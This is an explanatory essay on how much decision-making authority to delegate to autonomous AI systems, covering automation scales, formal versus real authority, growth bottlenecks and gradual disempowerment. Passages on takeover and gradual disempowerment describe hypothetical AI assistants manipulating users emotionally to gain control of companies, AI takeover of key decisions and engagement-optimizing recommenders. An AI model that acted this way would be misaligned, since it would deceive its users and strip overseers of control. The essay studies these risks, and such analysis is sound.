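# Human control of autonomous decision-making, and how much of it to trade for faster growth

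## What it means to hand decisions to a machine

Autonomous systems are machines and computer programs that choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one. A person or organization that uses such a system delegates to it the authority to make a class of decisions, with or without reviewing them later. The system's discretion is the range of choices it may make without a person's prior approval. Wider discretion saves people time and lets work proceed at machine speed, but more of what happens then follows from choices no person made. A firm faces this trade-off with each system it installs, and a society faces it across its whole economy, where delegating more may bring faster growth.

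A small manufacturer receives a supplier's invoice for $1,800. Its accounting software could handle the invoice in four ways. It could match the invoice to a purchase order and suggest paying on Friday, leaving the bookkeeper to make the payment. It could prepare the payment and hold it until the bookkeeper clicks "approve". It could schedule the payment for 5 p.m. and send it unless the bookkeeper cancels first. Or it could pay at once and list the payment in an evening report. If the bookkeeper does nothing, the money moves only in the last two cases, even though the sum and the software's skill at reading invoices may be the same in all four.

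Software is a tool when it only advises or assists and a person makes each decision. A human is in the loop when a person must approve an action before it happens, as when a bookkeeper clicks to approve each payment. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt, as when payments go out at 5 p.m. unless the bookkeeper stops them. If the bookkeeper sees the payments only in an evening report, it is too late to approve or stop them, and a bookkeeper who spots a mistake has to try to get the money back.

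An agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal over many steps without approval of each one. If the owner tells the software to keep suppliers paid and avoid late fees, and it then reads the mailbox, queries a doubtful bill, moves cash between accounts and pays, it is working as an agent. Usage varies a good deal. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition: OpenAI's stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently on a user's behalf, Anthropic's that a language model directs its own steps. The vagueness has practical costs, and they cite a 2026 user study in which some participants misjudged when they needed to take over. (Engineers also use "tool" for a function that an agent can call, such as a web search. That is a separate meaning.)

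### Scales of automation

Engineers graded arrangements like these long before language models existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulators. Nobody could then build a robot that could do this work alone, so they set out ten levels of partial automation. The computer offers no help at level 1, lists the options at level 2, and narrows them to a few at level 3. The four ways of handling the invoice correspond to levels 4 to 7.

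| What the software does | Level | The bookkeeper's position |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests one payment | 4 | Decides and acts |
| Pays if the bookkeeper approves | 5 | In the loop |
| Pays unless the bookkeeper vetoes in time | 6 | On the loop |
| Pays, then always reports | 7 | Reviews afterward |

Above level 7, the computer informs the human only on request (level 8), only if it decides to (level 9), or not at all (level 10).

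A single number describes most jobs poorly because they contain several steps. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore applied the levels separately to four types of function: acquiring information, analyzing it, deciding and acting. A company might fully automate the reading of invoices but keep the decision to pay at level 5. They also pointed out that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. A bookkeeper who once read bills now reads alerts about them, which takes a different skill.

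The scale has been applied more broadly than its inventors intended. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) noted that the title of the original three-page table limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Later researchers applied it to whole systems of people and machines, and Sheridan expressed surprise at how seriously they took it. This matters because almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if the task is small enough. The invoice software may have complete autonomy over one payment and none over the company's finances. Johnson and colleagues also doubted that the levels are ordered from less machine power to more. Software that narrows the options to a few ranks low on the scale, but if the bookkeeper has no other way of knowing what the options were, the software has already made much of the decision.

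*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposed a scale of autonomy based on the user's role. An operator directs the work, and the agent helps on demand. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent. A consultant provides expertise and preferences while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when a risky step needs permission, and an observer can only monitor it. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) now uses these five roles to sort agents by risk, with stricter governance for more autonomous agents.

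Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on simple work. They also distinguish autonomy from the power to act, since a program that runs calculations all day in the background has a lot of autonomy but little power to act. Better technology therefore does not by itself determine how much discretion a system has, because someone sets that level, either deliberately or by accepting a default.

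### Local control and overall control

These scales describe how much control a person has over particular decisions. Local control means that people close to a decision make it or can veto it. Overall control means that people can set the rules and aims of a whole system of decisions, and can change or stop that system.

Local control and overall control can each exist without the other. Suppose the manufacturer grows to 300 branches. Head office lets software pay every bill under $5,000 that matches an order, but it watches the weekly totals, lowers the ceiling when cash runs short and can switch the software off. Head office has kept overall control, but there is no local control because branch managers have no say in any payment. Now suppose instead that the 300 managers sign every payment by hand, but nobody adds the payments up or has the authority to cap them. A person decides on each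 payment, but nobody controls the total, so the company could become insolvent without anyone having chosen that outcome.

More automation can even give people more control over the result. *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, an essay on Homeland Security Newswire, objects that talk of levels of automation implies the user loses whatever control the machine gains. A programmable thermostat decides when to run the heating, and the homeowner gets better control of the temperature. A camera that sets its own focus and aperture leaves composition and timing to the photographer. These are somewhat favorable examples, though. The homeowner knows what temperature is comfortable, can feel whether the room has reached it, and loses little if it hasn't.

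*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general account. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals must not be a foregone conclusion. Someone who wants the sun to rise does not control the sunrise, because it would happen anyway. Achieving goals requires a control loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. For example, head office observes the week's payments and the bank balance, decides that spending is too high, and lowers the ceiling. The next week's figures show whether that worked, and the loop runs again.

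The loop can break at any of these points. Figures can arrive late or leave out what matters, the decision-maker can freeze or follow a rigid rule, and an action can come at the wrong moment. A loop also needs enough capacity to counteract the disturbances its environment produces, which includes acting often enough. Chin and colleagues take this requirement, the law of requisite variety, from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby. A thermostat that measures the temperature once a year can't control it, however powerful the boiler. The same requirement applies to a human on the loop. A bookkeeper who can cancel any of 4,000 pending payments but has only one hour a day to review them will stop very few.

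On this account, control is always control by someone, at some level. Chin and colleagues use the example of a delivery company that sets routes and schedules while its drivers decide how to drive. The company steers the drivers mostly indirectly, through constraints and bonuses. It can give up control of each turn of the wheel and still control whether parcels arrive. It could also lose control without anyone else gaining it. Similarly, if AI-generated fake evidence swamped the courts, judges would fail to do what they set out to do, even though no machine would be running the courts.

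### Formal and real authority

A signature is weak evidence of who made a decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why, using a model of firms. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A superior with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate. But if she knows much less than he does and their aims are similar enough, she will usually do better by approving whatever he proposes, which gives him real authority.

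In the model the two of them face several possible projects that look identical until someone investigates, and at least one of them would be very bad. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability E, the subordinate with probability e, and each can raise the odds by spending more effort. Her favorite project is worth B to her. His favorite is worth a fraction α of that, where α measures how closely their interests agree. With formal authority in her hands, her expected payoff is

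E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − (the cost of her own effort).

The first term covers cases in which she is informed and chooses for herself. The second covers cases in which she is uninformed, he is informed, and she approves his proposal. Suppose she understands one proposal in ten and he understands nine in ten. Although she can always overrule him, she makes the choice 10 percent of the time and he makes it 81 percent of the time. In the remaining 9 percent, neither knows enough and nothing happens. If his favorite is worth 70 percent as much to her as her own, she gets about two-thirds of the best possible result, before counting her effort.

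Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority to subordinates while the superior keeps the formal right to decide. Two of these are overload, because a superior with many subordinates has less attention for each, and urgency, because a decision that cannot wait leaves no time to investigate. Both apply to people who supervise large amounts of fast software.

The other half of their theory applies less well to machines. They argue that a firm can gain from weak oversight, since a subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to look for good projects. In their model, the best-run firm deliberately overloads its managers to make its promise not to interfere credible. Invoice software, by contrast, checks bills just as thoroughly after a bookkeeper overrules it. Where a machine's effort does not depend on whether its decisions are accepted, loosening control no longer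 brings that benefit and only saves human attention.

The model also allows a compromise between prior approval and full delegation, in which the subordinate acts and the superior can reverse the decision afterward at a cost. She will reverse it only when the stakes exceed that cost. If recovering a mistaken payment takes $200 of staff time, the company will let a $50 error stand and pursue a $5,000 one. Review after the fact therefore doesn't protect people from mistakes that are too expensive to reverse, or from actions that cannot be undone.

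### From one invoice to an economy

In *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2014) extended the problem from the single firm to the whole economy. He predicted that human-level AI would raise growth rates at least tenfold until resource limits began to slow growth. Machines would speed up research and could build more machines, so output would no longer depend on how fast the human population grows. He also noted that the time the world economy took to double had fallen from over 1,500 years about ten thousand years ago to about 150 years in the seventeenth century and about 15 in the twentieth. He granted that recent decades had departed from this trend, and took the history only as a reason not to be surprised by much faster growth.

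He also expected human wages to fall, and he thought human values might stop being the only goals that shape the future. He considered this last outcome easier to prevent through coordinated action than the other two. As part of his reasoning, he asked readers to imagine a minority of 7 billion people trying to manage the equivalent of 7 trillion knowledge workers, and then 70 trillion.

If all 7 billion people, infants included, supervised 7 trillion machine workers, each person would have 1,000 to watch. In an eight-hour day, that leaves about 29 seconds per worker. With 70 trillion workers, it leaves about 3 seconds. Christiano wrote of a minority supervising, and if one person in ten did so, even 7 trillion workers would get only about 3 seconds each. The machines could also keep working after the eight hours ended. In the terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, E falls towards zero for almost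 everything the machines do, and human approval becomes a formality.

This arithmetic rules out close local control of such an economy. People might still keep overall control by setting rules, checking samples or using other machines as monitors, just as a head office can run a company without looking at each invoice. Christiano doubted that this would be enough. He pictured companies under automated management pursuing profit or some other goal that is useful to society only as a means, while machines left to themselves outnumbered and outperformed those under close management. Whether that happens depends on how well rules and samples convey what people want, which the figure of 29 seconds a day doesn't measure.

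How much a society should delegate to machines depends on how much discretion a system needs to be useful, how quickly the stakes rise as people delegate more, how much human control slows growth, and how much growth that control is worth giving up. Advocates of wide delegation would give machines broad authority and correct them through rules and results, because waiting for human approval loses much of the machines' value. Advocates of human control would have people make or approve the decisions that matter, and accept slower growth in return. Others would delegate only as far as people can afford to check that the results are what they wanted, and delegate more as checking gets cheaper.

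## The case for giving autonomous systems wide discretion

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could stay safe by staying a tool. His model was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. Other software could likewise compute the best action and report it without carrying it out. People would get the benefit of the machine's intelligence and still make every decision themselves. The arguments for wide discretion are largely that this arrangement would mean giving up a great deal, or would not last.

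### Why an agent should outperform an adviser

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay that the independent writer Gwern had put online by 2017, begins with the economic argument that people want things done, and advice is only a step towards that. A driver, for example, wants to arrive and would happily skip both the directions and the driving. Advice is also slower, because someone has to act on it. If a human overseer takes up half the time a high-speed trading program needs for each decision, even infinitely fast software could only double the program's speed, and a rival firm without the overseer would win the trades.

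The overseer may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later, human players mostly picked among moves that the software suggested. From around 2007, by Gwern's account, people increasingly lost games through their own errors, including mouse slips, and their contribution shrank to preparing openings. Human review is worth having only while it corrects more mistakes than it introduces. Chess passed that point early, but it is a favorable case for machines because every game has a clear result and losing one does little harm.

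Gwern also argues that freedom to act should make a system more intelligent. An adviser trained on a fixed set of examples has to learn from whatever the set contains, while a system that chooses its own examples can pick ones that fill gaps in its knowledge. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a glue fails. Locating it to within a degree would take on the order of a thousand tests at random temperatures. A system that chose each temperature based on earlier results could start at 500, move to 250 or 750, and keep halving the range until it found the answer, after about ten tests. Real problems are rarely this tidy, but Gwern cites theoretical results with savings of this size on simple ones.

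Letting a system choose how much to compute helps in a similar way, because it can spend seconds on an easy question and hours on a hard one. Acting also produces experience that no existing record contains. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games. It then played against itself, explored positions that never came up in those games, and went from professional to superhuman strength. Experts don't make the worst mistakes, so a program that has learned only from records of their behavior can respond badly in situations they would have avoided.

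Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except give advice. The proof requires that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and enough time to benefit from exploring. It also compares only the best systems of each kind. An owner choosing between a mediocre agent and a mediocre tool has to consider what the agent might break.

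Much of the argument about intelligence concerns internal choices, such as which examples to train on and how long to think. Software can make these choices while a bookkeeper still approves every payment. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from the power to act, and a system could make most of these gains with plenty of autonomy but little power to act. Gwern argues, however, that no sharp boundary separates a program from its surroundings. Google Maps changes the traffic it reports on, because drivers follow its directions. YouTube once recommended videos by predicting what a viewer would watch next, then switched to a system trained on the later effects of its recommendations. The work's lead author called it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. The system was still nominally a tool, because viewers could ignore every suggestion, but it had gained much of the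 benefit of being an agent and some of an agent's influence.

*Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. If someone asks a tool for the best plan given their resources, those resources include the tool itself, which may be the most capable one they have. The best plan will therefore often be to let the tool carry it out. Eric Drexler, however, argued in 2019 that narrow tools would win out economically despite the advantages of agency. Large language models have since provided some evidence for both sides. Most of their knowledge came from predicting a fixed body of text, as a tool would, but companies then trained them further to act as agents because customers wanted work done.

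### The cost of a veto

Requiring human approval can limit what an AI achieves even when nobody is in a hurry. In a 2018 interview with the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, Christiano imagined an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and justifies it with physics no human can follow. The people in charge can approve the design and see whether the results are good, or refuse because they don't understand it. If they refuse, Christiano said, they are "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

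Aghion and Tirole's model of a superior and a subordinate suggests how much people could lose by vetoing whatever they don't understand. In the earlier example, the superior understood one proposal in ten and the subordinate understood nine. She got about 67 percent of the best possible result by approving what she couldn't assess, but would get only 10 percent by vetoing it. Replacing the subordinate with a machine that understands 99 proposals in 100 raises the first figure to 72 percent but leaves the second at 10. Under a strict veto, her own understanding limits the result, so better machines bring no benefit until people understand more.

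People have other grounds for approving a proposal, however. Patients take medicines whose workings nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they help. Engineers can test a strange design by building a small version first. Christiano's dilemma is most severe for proposals that people can neither follow nor easily test, and he did not offer it as a reason to approve every proposal. He was working on a way to make it less severe, in which a human overseer uses several copies of the AI as assistants to help judge more of what it does.

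### The slowest step

Suppose a loan application takes 10 hours to process, of which nine are work that software could do and one is a loan officer's review. If software does its part 100 times faster, the whole process takes about 65 minutes, which is about 9 times faster than before. If software also does the review 100 times faster, the process takes six minutes, which is 100 times faster than before.

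| How much faster the software works | Speed-up if a person keeps the one-hour review | Speed-up if software does everything |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 | 10 |
| 100 times | 9.2 | 100 |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 | 1,000 |

With the review in place, no software can make the process more than 10 times faster. Handling many applications at once doesn't remove this limit, because each still needs an hour of an officer's time, and an officer who works eight hours a day can review only eight.

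Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, applied this reasoning to a whole economy. Growiec, an economist at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, modeled a task with two necessary parts. In simplified notation, output relative to its starting level is

[π·m^ε + (1 − π)·h^ε]^(1/ε), with ε < 0.

Here m is the amount of the automatable part that gets done, as a multiple of the starting amount, h is the same multiple for the part that only people can do, and π is the initial share of the automatable part. The number ε measures how well more of one part makes up for a shortage of the other, and values further below zero mean it makes up for less. With π = 0.9, ε = −1, m = 100 and h = 1, the formula gives 9.2, as in the loan example, and output can't exceed 10 times h however large m becomes. With ε = −0.5 and the other values unchanged, output rises to about 28 times its starting level,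 and the ceiling is 100 times h. How much a human bottleneck limits output therefore depends heavily on ε, which Growiec's theory takes as given.

As machines take over the first part, people move into the second, which raises h until everyone has moved. If the population doesn't grow and workers don't become more productive, the economy eventually stagnates. The scarcity of human work holds back growth but also keeps workers well paid, and labor's share of income rises towards 100 percent. If machines can do both parts, growth continues and labor's share falls towards zero.

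Growiec (2024), in *Existential Risk from Transformative AI*, illustrates the difference between partial and full automation with two booksellers. Borders automated its inventory and invoicing but still failed, while he writes that Amazon offered the entire service without any human input. This overstates the case, since Amazon relies on a very large workforce in its warehouses and delivery vans. His economy-wide evidence is more suggestive. He notes that the world's capacity to store, send and process data doubles every two or three years, while world output takes 20 to 30. He attributes the gap to tasks that computers could only partly do, and to the oversight and management decisions that people still had to provide. Full automation would remove that constraint, and he thinks growth could then be ten times faster. Slow adoption or low demand for extra computing might also explain some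 of the gap.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, extend the argument to the high-level managerial, political and military decisions that production depends on. If people make these decisions, they become the bottleneck. A growth explosion would therefore require what Growiec and Prettner call an AI takeover, in which AI makes the most important decisions and humans can't interfere. They expect powerful AI to raise growth even if people keep those decisions, but by much less.

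*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* accepts that the slowest task sets the growth rate in the long run, but points out that partial automation can still bring temporary explosive growth. Similarly, the loan process became nine times faster before the officer gave up anything. Reasoning from loan reviews to high-level decisions is also doubtful, because each loan takes an hour of review, whereas a spending ceiling, once set, applies to a million payments as easily as to a hundred. Setting the rules holds growth back only when the rules need to change faster than people can change them. The bottleneck argument is therefore much stronger against local control, where a person handles each case, than against overall control.

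### Where the knowledge is

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning fails because no planner can collect the knowledge that good economic decisions depend on. A shipper knows which truck is coming back half empty, and a shopkeeper knows what will sell on a wet Tuesday. Much of this knowledge is hard to put into words or goes out of date before it reaches a central office, so decisions should rest with the people on the spot.

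In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) accept that decisions should be made where the knowledge is, but they expect AI to move that knowledge. They model a headquarters and local managers, such as a franchise and the people who run its cafés, and ask who should own the cafés and so have the final say over them. If a manager can't pass on her knowledge of her neighborhood, she should own her café. The café is worth little without that knowledge, and as its owner she profits from learning more even if her deal with the franchise falls through.

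AI weakens her position first by codifying what she knows. Software can extract know-how from sales records, sensors and transcripts, and headquarters can then copy it at almost no cost. At that point the gains from running the cafés together begin to count. Let λ be the factor by which joint direction raises the value of a manager's extra effort, and let a be the share of the ordinary value that she could realize alone. With two cafés, central ownership is sure to produce more if

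λ > 1 + 3a.

If she could realize a fifth of the value alone, joint direction has to make her effort more than 60 percent more valuable.

AI also lets headquarters process more information. A head office with perfect data on every café would once have lacked the attention to use it. If there are N cafés and headquarters can process information about only K of them, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) · [1 + a·(N + 1)/(N − 1)].

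With 100 cafés and *a* still equal to 1/5, λ must be above 12 if headquarters can handle 10 cafés, but only above about 1.2 if it can handle all 100. The threshold falls entirely because headquarters can process more, since the cafés and their managers are unchanged.

Some firms centralized decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level," said its co-founder Debbi Fields. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and its central managers decided what each store would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the four largest firms' share of US retailing rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. That fits their model, but market share can grow for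 many reasons and doesn't measure who makes the decisions inside a firm.

This is an argument for taking discretion away from people on the spot, but it doesn't settle who should have it at the center. People at headquarters could use AI to inform their own decisions, or let it decide. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect some decisions to stay local, such as those that involve rare situations with little data, or that can't wait for a signal to travel. They worry that concentrating economic power would also concentrate political power.

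Frey (2025) argues in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* that central control would suppress the experiments on which growth depends. Central control works well for refining a known process, but when nobody yet knows which technology will succeed, finding out takes many independent attempts, and a central authority tends to back only a few. By 1980 Japanese autoworkers were 17 percent more productive than American ones, and about two-thirds of Japanese research and development went into improving processes. Japan then fell behind when the leading edge of innovation moved to software. In the United States, by contrast, antitrust authorities made room for new firms by breaking up AT&T.

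Countries differ in too many ways for such comparisons to isolate the effect of central control. Frey's comparison of Silicon Valley with the more hierarchical technology cluster along Route 128 near Boston is better because both were in the same country. Silicon Valley pulled ahead. His objection also covers the discovery of new kinds of business. The café model leaves this out, although its managers do choose how much effort to invest. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig grant that local decisions may work better in times of innovation and turbulence.

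Frey's reply is a stronger objection to one central system than to autonomous systems in general. A thousand competing firms could each give their agents wide discretion and still run a thousand experiments, as long as the agents don't all make the same choices.

### Trust and repair

Most of the people who make these arguments predict wide delegation but don't recommend it. Gwern expects pressure for more agency whatever anyone prefers. Growiec wants governments to regulate AI and consider slowing it down, and in his work with Prettner a planner acting for humanity might choose not to build such AI at all. Even outright opponents predict wide delegation. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, warns that laboratories are making AI agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. Even if firms will delegate because their rivals do, it doesn't follow that they should.

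Outright recommendations tend to be more modest. *The Enterprise Automation Imperative* (2019), from the US technology think tank ITIF, called for more automation to help with slow wage growth, aging populations and public debt. It covered automation in general and predates today's agents. Jeff Dean of Google has urged engineers to use machine learning wherever a computer system makes decisions by rule of thumb, such as how to schedule jobs on a server or when to resend lost data.

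Basing a recommendation on these predictions requires assuming that the systems pursue what their owners want. In Aghion and Tirole's formula, a superior gains from approving a proposal blindly only if the subordinate's favorite project has some value to her. If the project instead does harm equal to 20 percent of the value of her best result, blind approval leaves her about 6 percent worse off than doing nothing, and the strict veto, which yields only 10 percent, is the better policy. This problem can arise in practice. Christiano used YouTube's recommendations as an example of an algorithm whose goal might not be the one its users would choose, so that people spend more time on the site without their lives getting better. Such a system could still be a great success by the company's measure.

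The other assumption is that people can repair the errors. Christiano's option of signing off and watching the results makes sense only if bad results can still be corrected. Dean's examples meet this condition. If a new rule for scheduling jobs slows the servers down, engineers see it within minutes and restore the old one. Growiec and Prettner expect an AI takeover to be irreversible, so the system's goals would have to be right on the first attempt.

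## The case for keeping people in charge of decisions

Many people who want humans to stay in charge accept that firms will hand decisions to machines that make them better. They object to what happens afterward. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, a 2024 page by Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, sets out the reasoning in five steps. (AI Impacts is a research group, and "x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.)

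1. AI systems become much better than people at making decisions.
2. People therefore give them most decisions in which competence matters.
3. AI systems can often take other decisions too, because their skill lets them manipulate situations.
4. Once AI systems make most decisions, people lose control of the future.
5. A future that people don't control goes badly by human values.

People would hand some decisions to machines that were cheaper or faster, even if the machines were no wiser than people. It is harder to tell whether a machine does better than a person at sentencing a defendant or setting a city's budget than at playing chess, because people disagree about what a good sentence or budget would achieve.

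People also have reasons other than competence for keeping control of a decision. Citizens vote because they have to live under the result, whether or not they are the best judges of policy. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that people and organizations will keep most of the control over advanced AI, and that controlling AI will take up a growing share of human work. That forecast assumes that AI transforms the economy over decades and leaves out superintelligence, which the essay treats as an incoherent idea.

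AI Impacts quotes the researcher Richard Ngo on how AI could take decisions that nobody gave it. He gives the example of personal assistants that manipulate users emotionally and feed them biased information until the assistants effectively control large companies. The argument does not depend on AI taking decisions this way, though, because people may hand over most decisions willingly.

The main counterargument is that people don't generally seem to lose power by owning software that is far better than they are at its tasks, even when it makes many "decisions" while doing what they want. A spam filter judges thousands of messages a year without making the mailbox's owner less powerful, so the number of decisions software makes is a poor measure of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise notes that dependence on AI doesn't necessarily disempower people. Disempowerment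 is permanent only if people lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it.

This is good evidence about software so far, which mostly does narrow jobs towards aims that people set. Someone who dislikes their spam filter, for example, can switch it off. It is weaker evidence about systems that also advise on the aims, choose the suppliers and design their own replacements.

Replying to a forum post by Kulveit (2025), Matthew Barnett suggested that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. The aristocracy lost influence through the industrial revolution, and few people now regret it. But the aristocrats lost power to other human beings, who shared most of their basic needs. The comparison is reassuring only if AI systems, or the institutions they run, would pursue goals similar to human ones.

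### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gradual Disempowerment* how delegation could lead to a loss of control even if no AI system seeks power. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also need people's work, taxes and cooperation, which limits how badly they can treat people. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

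In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and payments for labor have stayed near 60 percent of GDP for over a century. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and because somebody pays the buyer for work too. If AI does the work, most people lose their wages, and with them much of their say over what the economy produces.

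Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms to replace workers with AI. A skilled worker takes years to train, while a company can copy a skilled program for the cost of the computing. Employers also pay taxes and meet safety standards for human workers that have few equivalents for AI. Automation can also speed up because people expect it. If students stop training as translators because they expect software to take the jobs, employers will have fewer translators to hire and more reason to use the software.

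The result could be relative or absolute disempowerment. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while the share of it that people direct falls from 90 percent to 20 percent. People would direct more than twice as much output as before, but most of the economy would serve other ends. This is relative disempowerment, and rising prosperity could hide it. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

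States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to citizens they don't need to tax. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits might behave similarly. If machines also did the policing, no officers would be left to refuse an order to fire on a crowd. But a state's source of income doesn't determine how it treats its citizens. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

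Culture has had a similar safeguard, since ideas that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities. AI systems that create and pass on ideas could keep such ideas in circulation even if no people held them. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example in "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models could then take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

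Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that these systems will correct each other, for instance, that voters will make the state protect workers from the market. First, influence between systems can also work against people, as when tobacco companies used their wealth to shape policy and public attitudes. Second, the same incentives to adopt AI act on all the systems at once. Third, a remedy in one system can put more strain on another. If a government taxes AI companies and sends everyone a monthly payment, the payments replace lost wages, but citizens then rely for their income on a state that no longer depends on them.

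*Memetic Capture* (2026) starts with culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern. It argues that distorted values lead to bad politics and weak regulation, which speed up AI adoption and distort culture further. It cites the political effects of social media algorithms as evidence, but much else changed in politics over the same years. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real chatbot use, adds that before people compete with autonomous agents, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are more efficient, and the AI distorts the values expressed in their work, important work could drift away from human values even with a person involved in all of it.

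Tom Davidson disputes the economic part of this argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that when wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people, and that if AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them heavily. He therefore expects power to concentrate among a few people. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI (AI that does what people want) is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose power while truthful AI advisers warned them.

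His objection offers little reassurance to everyone else. A citizen with no job, no shares and no leverage over the government has lost influence whether a machine or a billionaire gained it. Even owners depend on the state to enforce their property rights, and they would have no wages to fall back on if it stopped.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios also include only feedback loops that make things worse. Societies in them slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas real societies have movements, conflicts and backlashes that can slow or reverse a trend. He thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could provoke an upheaval before it arrives. This is a good reason to doubt any forecast of a smooth decline, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to make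 protest harder.

### Tools instead of autonomous agents

In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), Anthony Aguirre of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute proposes not building the systems that would take over most decisions. The executive summary defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, at or above the level of the most capable people. Aguirre would prohibit that combination but permit systems with one or two of the properties, taking more care with those that have two. For example, an auction bidding program is autonomous but narrow and not very capable, while AlphaGo is extremely capable but can only play Go.

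Aguirre thinks people would lose control of AGI even if it obeyed them. In the chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, he imagines a chief executive whose rivals use AGI aides. Her own aide keeps giving good advice, until all she does is click "yes, go ahead". In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she keeps formal authority but loses real authority. He then asks whether a chief executive could keep up if everyone else in the company worked a hundred times faster than she did. For systems smarter than humans, he compares the person in charge to a fern that controls General Motors because the bylaws require the company to do what the fern wants.

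Shareholders steer General Motors without understanding most of what it does, but its managers are people who work at human speed and whom a court can punish. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), Aguirre argues in a later essay, *Control Inversion*, that AI will absorb power from its users as it becomes more autonomous, instead of giving them power as a tool does.

His alternative, which he calls Tool AI, keeps people closely involved and leaves key decisions to them. Where a tool does act autonomously, another chapter, *Engineering the future*, requires a guarantee that limits what it can do. The guarantee must include a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure. Ideally the reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down. When he wrote, such proofs existed only for short programs and simple properties, and he hoped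 AI would extend them.

Governments would enforce the limit by tracking and capping the computing power that developers use to train AI models and to run them. Aguirre thinks governments could enforce the caps through chipmakers, because only a handful of companies make the specialized chips. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, and the riskiest systems would face the tightest rules. Humanity might later choose to build more powerful systems, once it knew how to do so safely.

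Aguirre concedes that cures for diseases would take longer, which he calls a real drawback. He argues that waiting is still better because people can get the benefits later, while a rushed mistake could be permanent. This argument is strong for humanity as a whole but weaker for a patient who will die before the delayed cure arrives.

The MIT economist and Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu is more concerned with who takes the final action. His op-ed *Two Models for Agentic AI* (2025) contrasts AI that advises people with AI that acts on their behalf. He thinks the difference matters most when two sides could both gain from a deal but disagree about the terms.

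Suppose a part costs a supplier $60 to make and is worth $100 to a manufacturer. Two people might settle on $80. If the manufacturer used an agent that never paid more than $61, a supplier with no other buyer would accept $61, because a dollar of profit is better than none. But if the supplier then bought an agent that never accepted less than $99, there would be no sale, and the two firms would lose the $40 gain they could have shared. Acemoglu compares this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and crash if neither swerves. Most people lack the nerve to bargain like this, he argues, and an agent that only gave advice could recommend it but couldn't make them do it.

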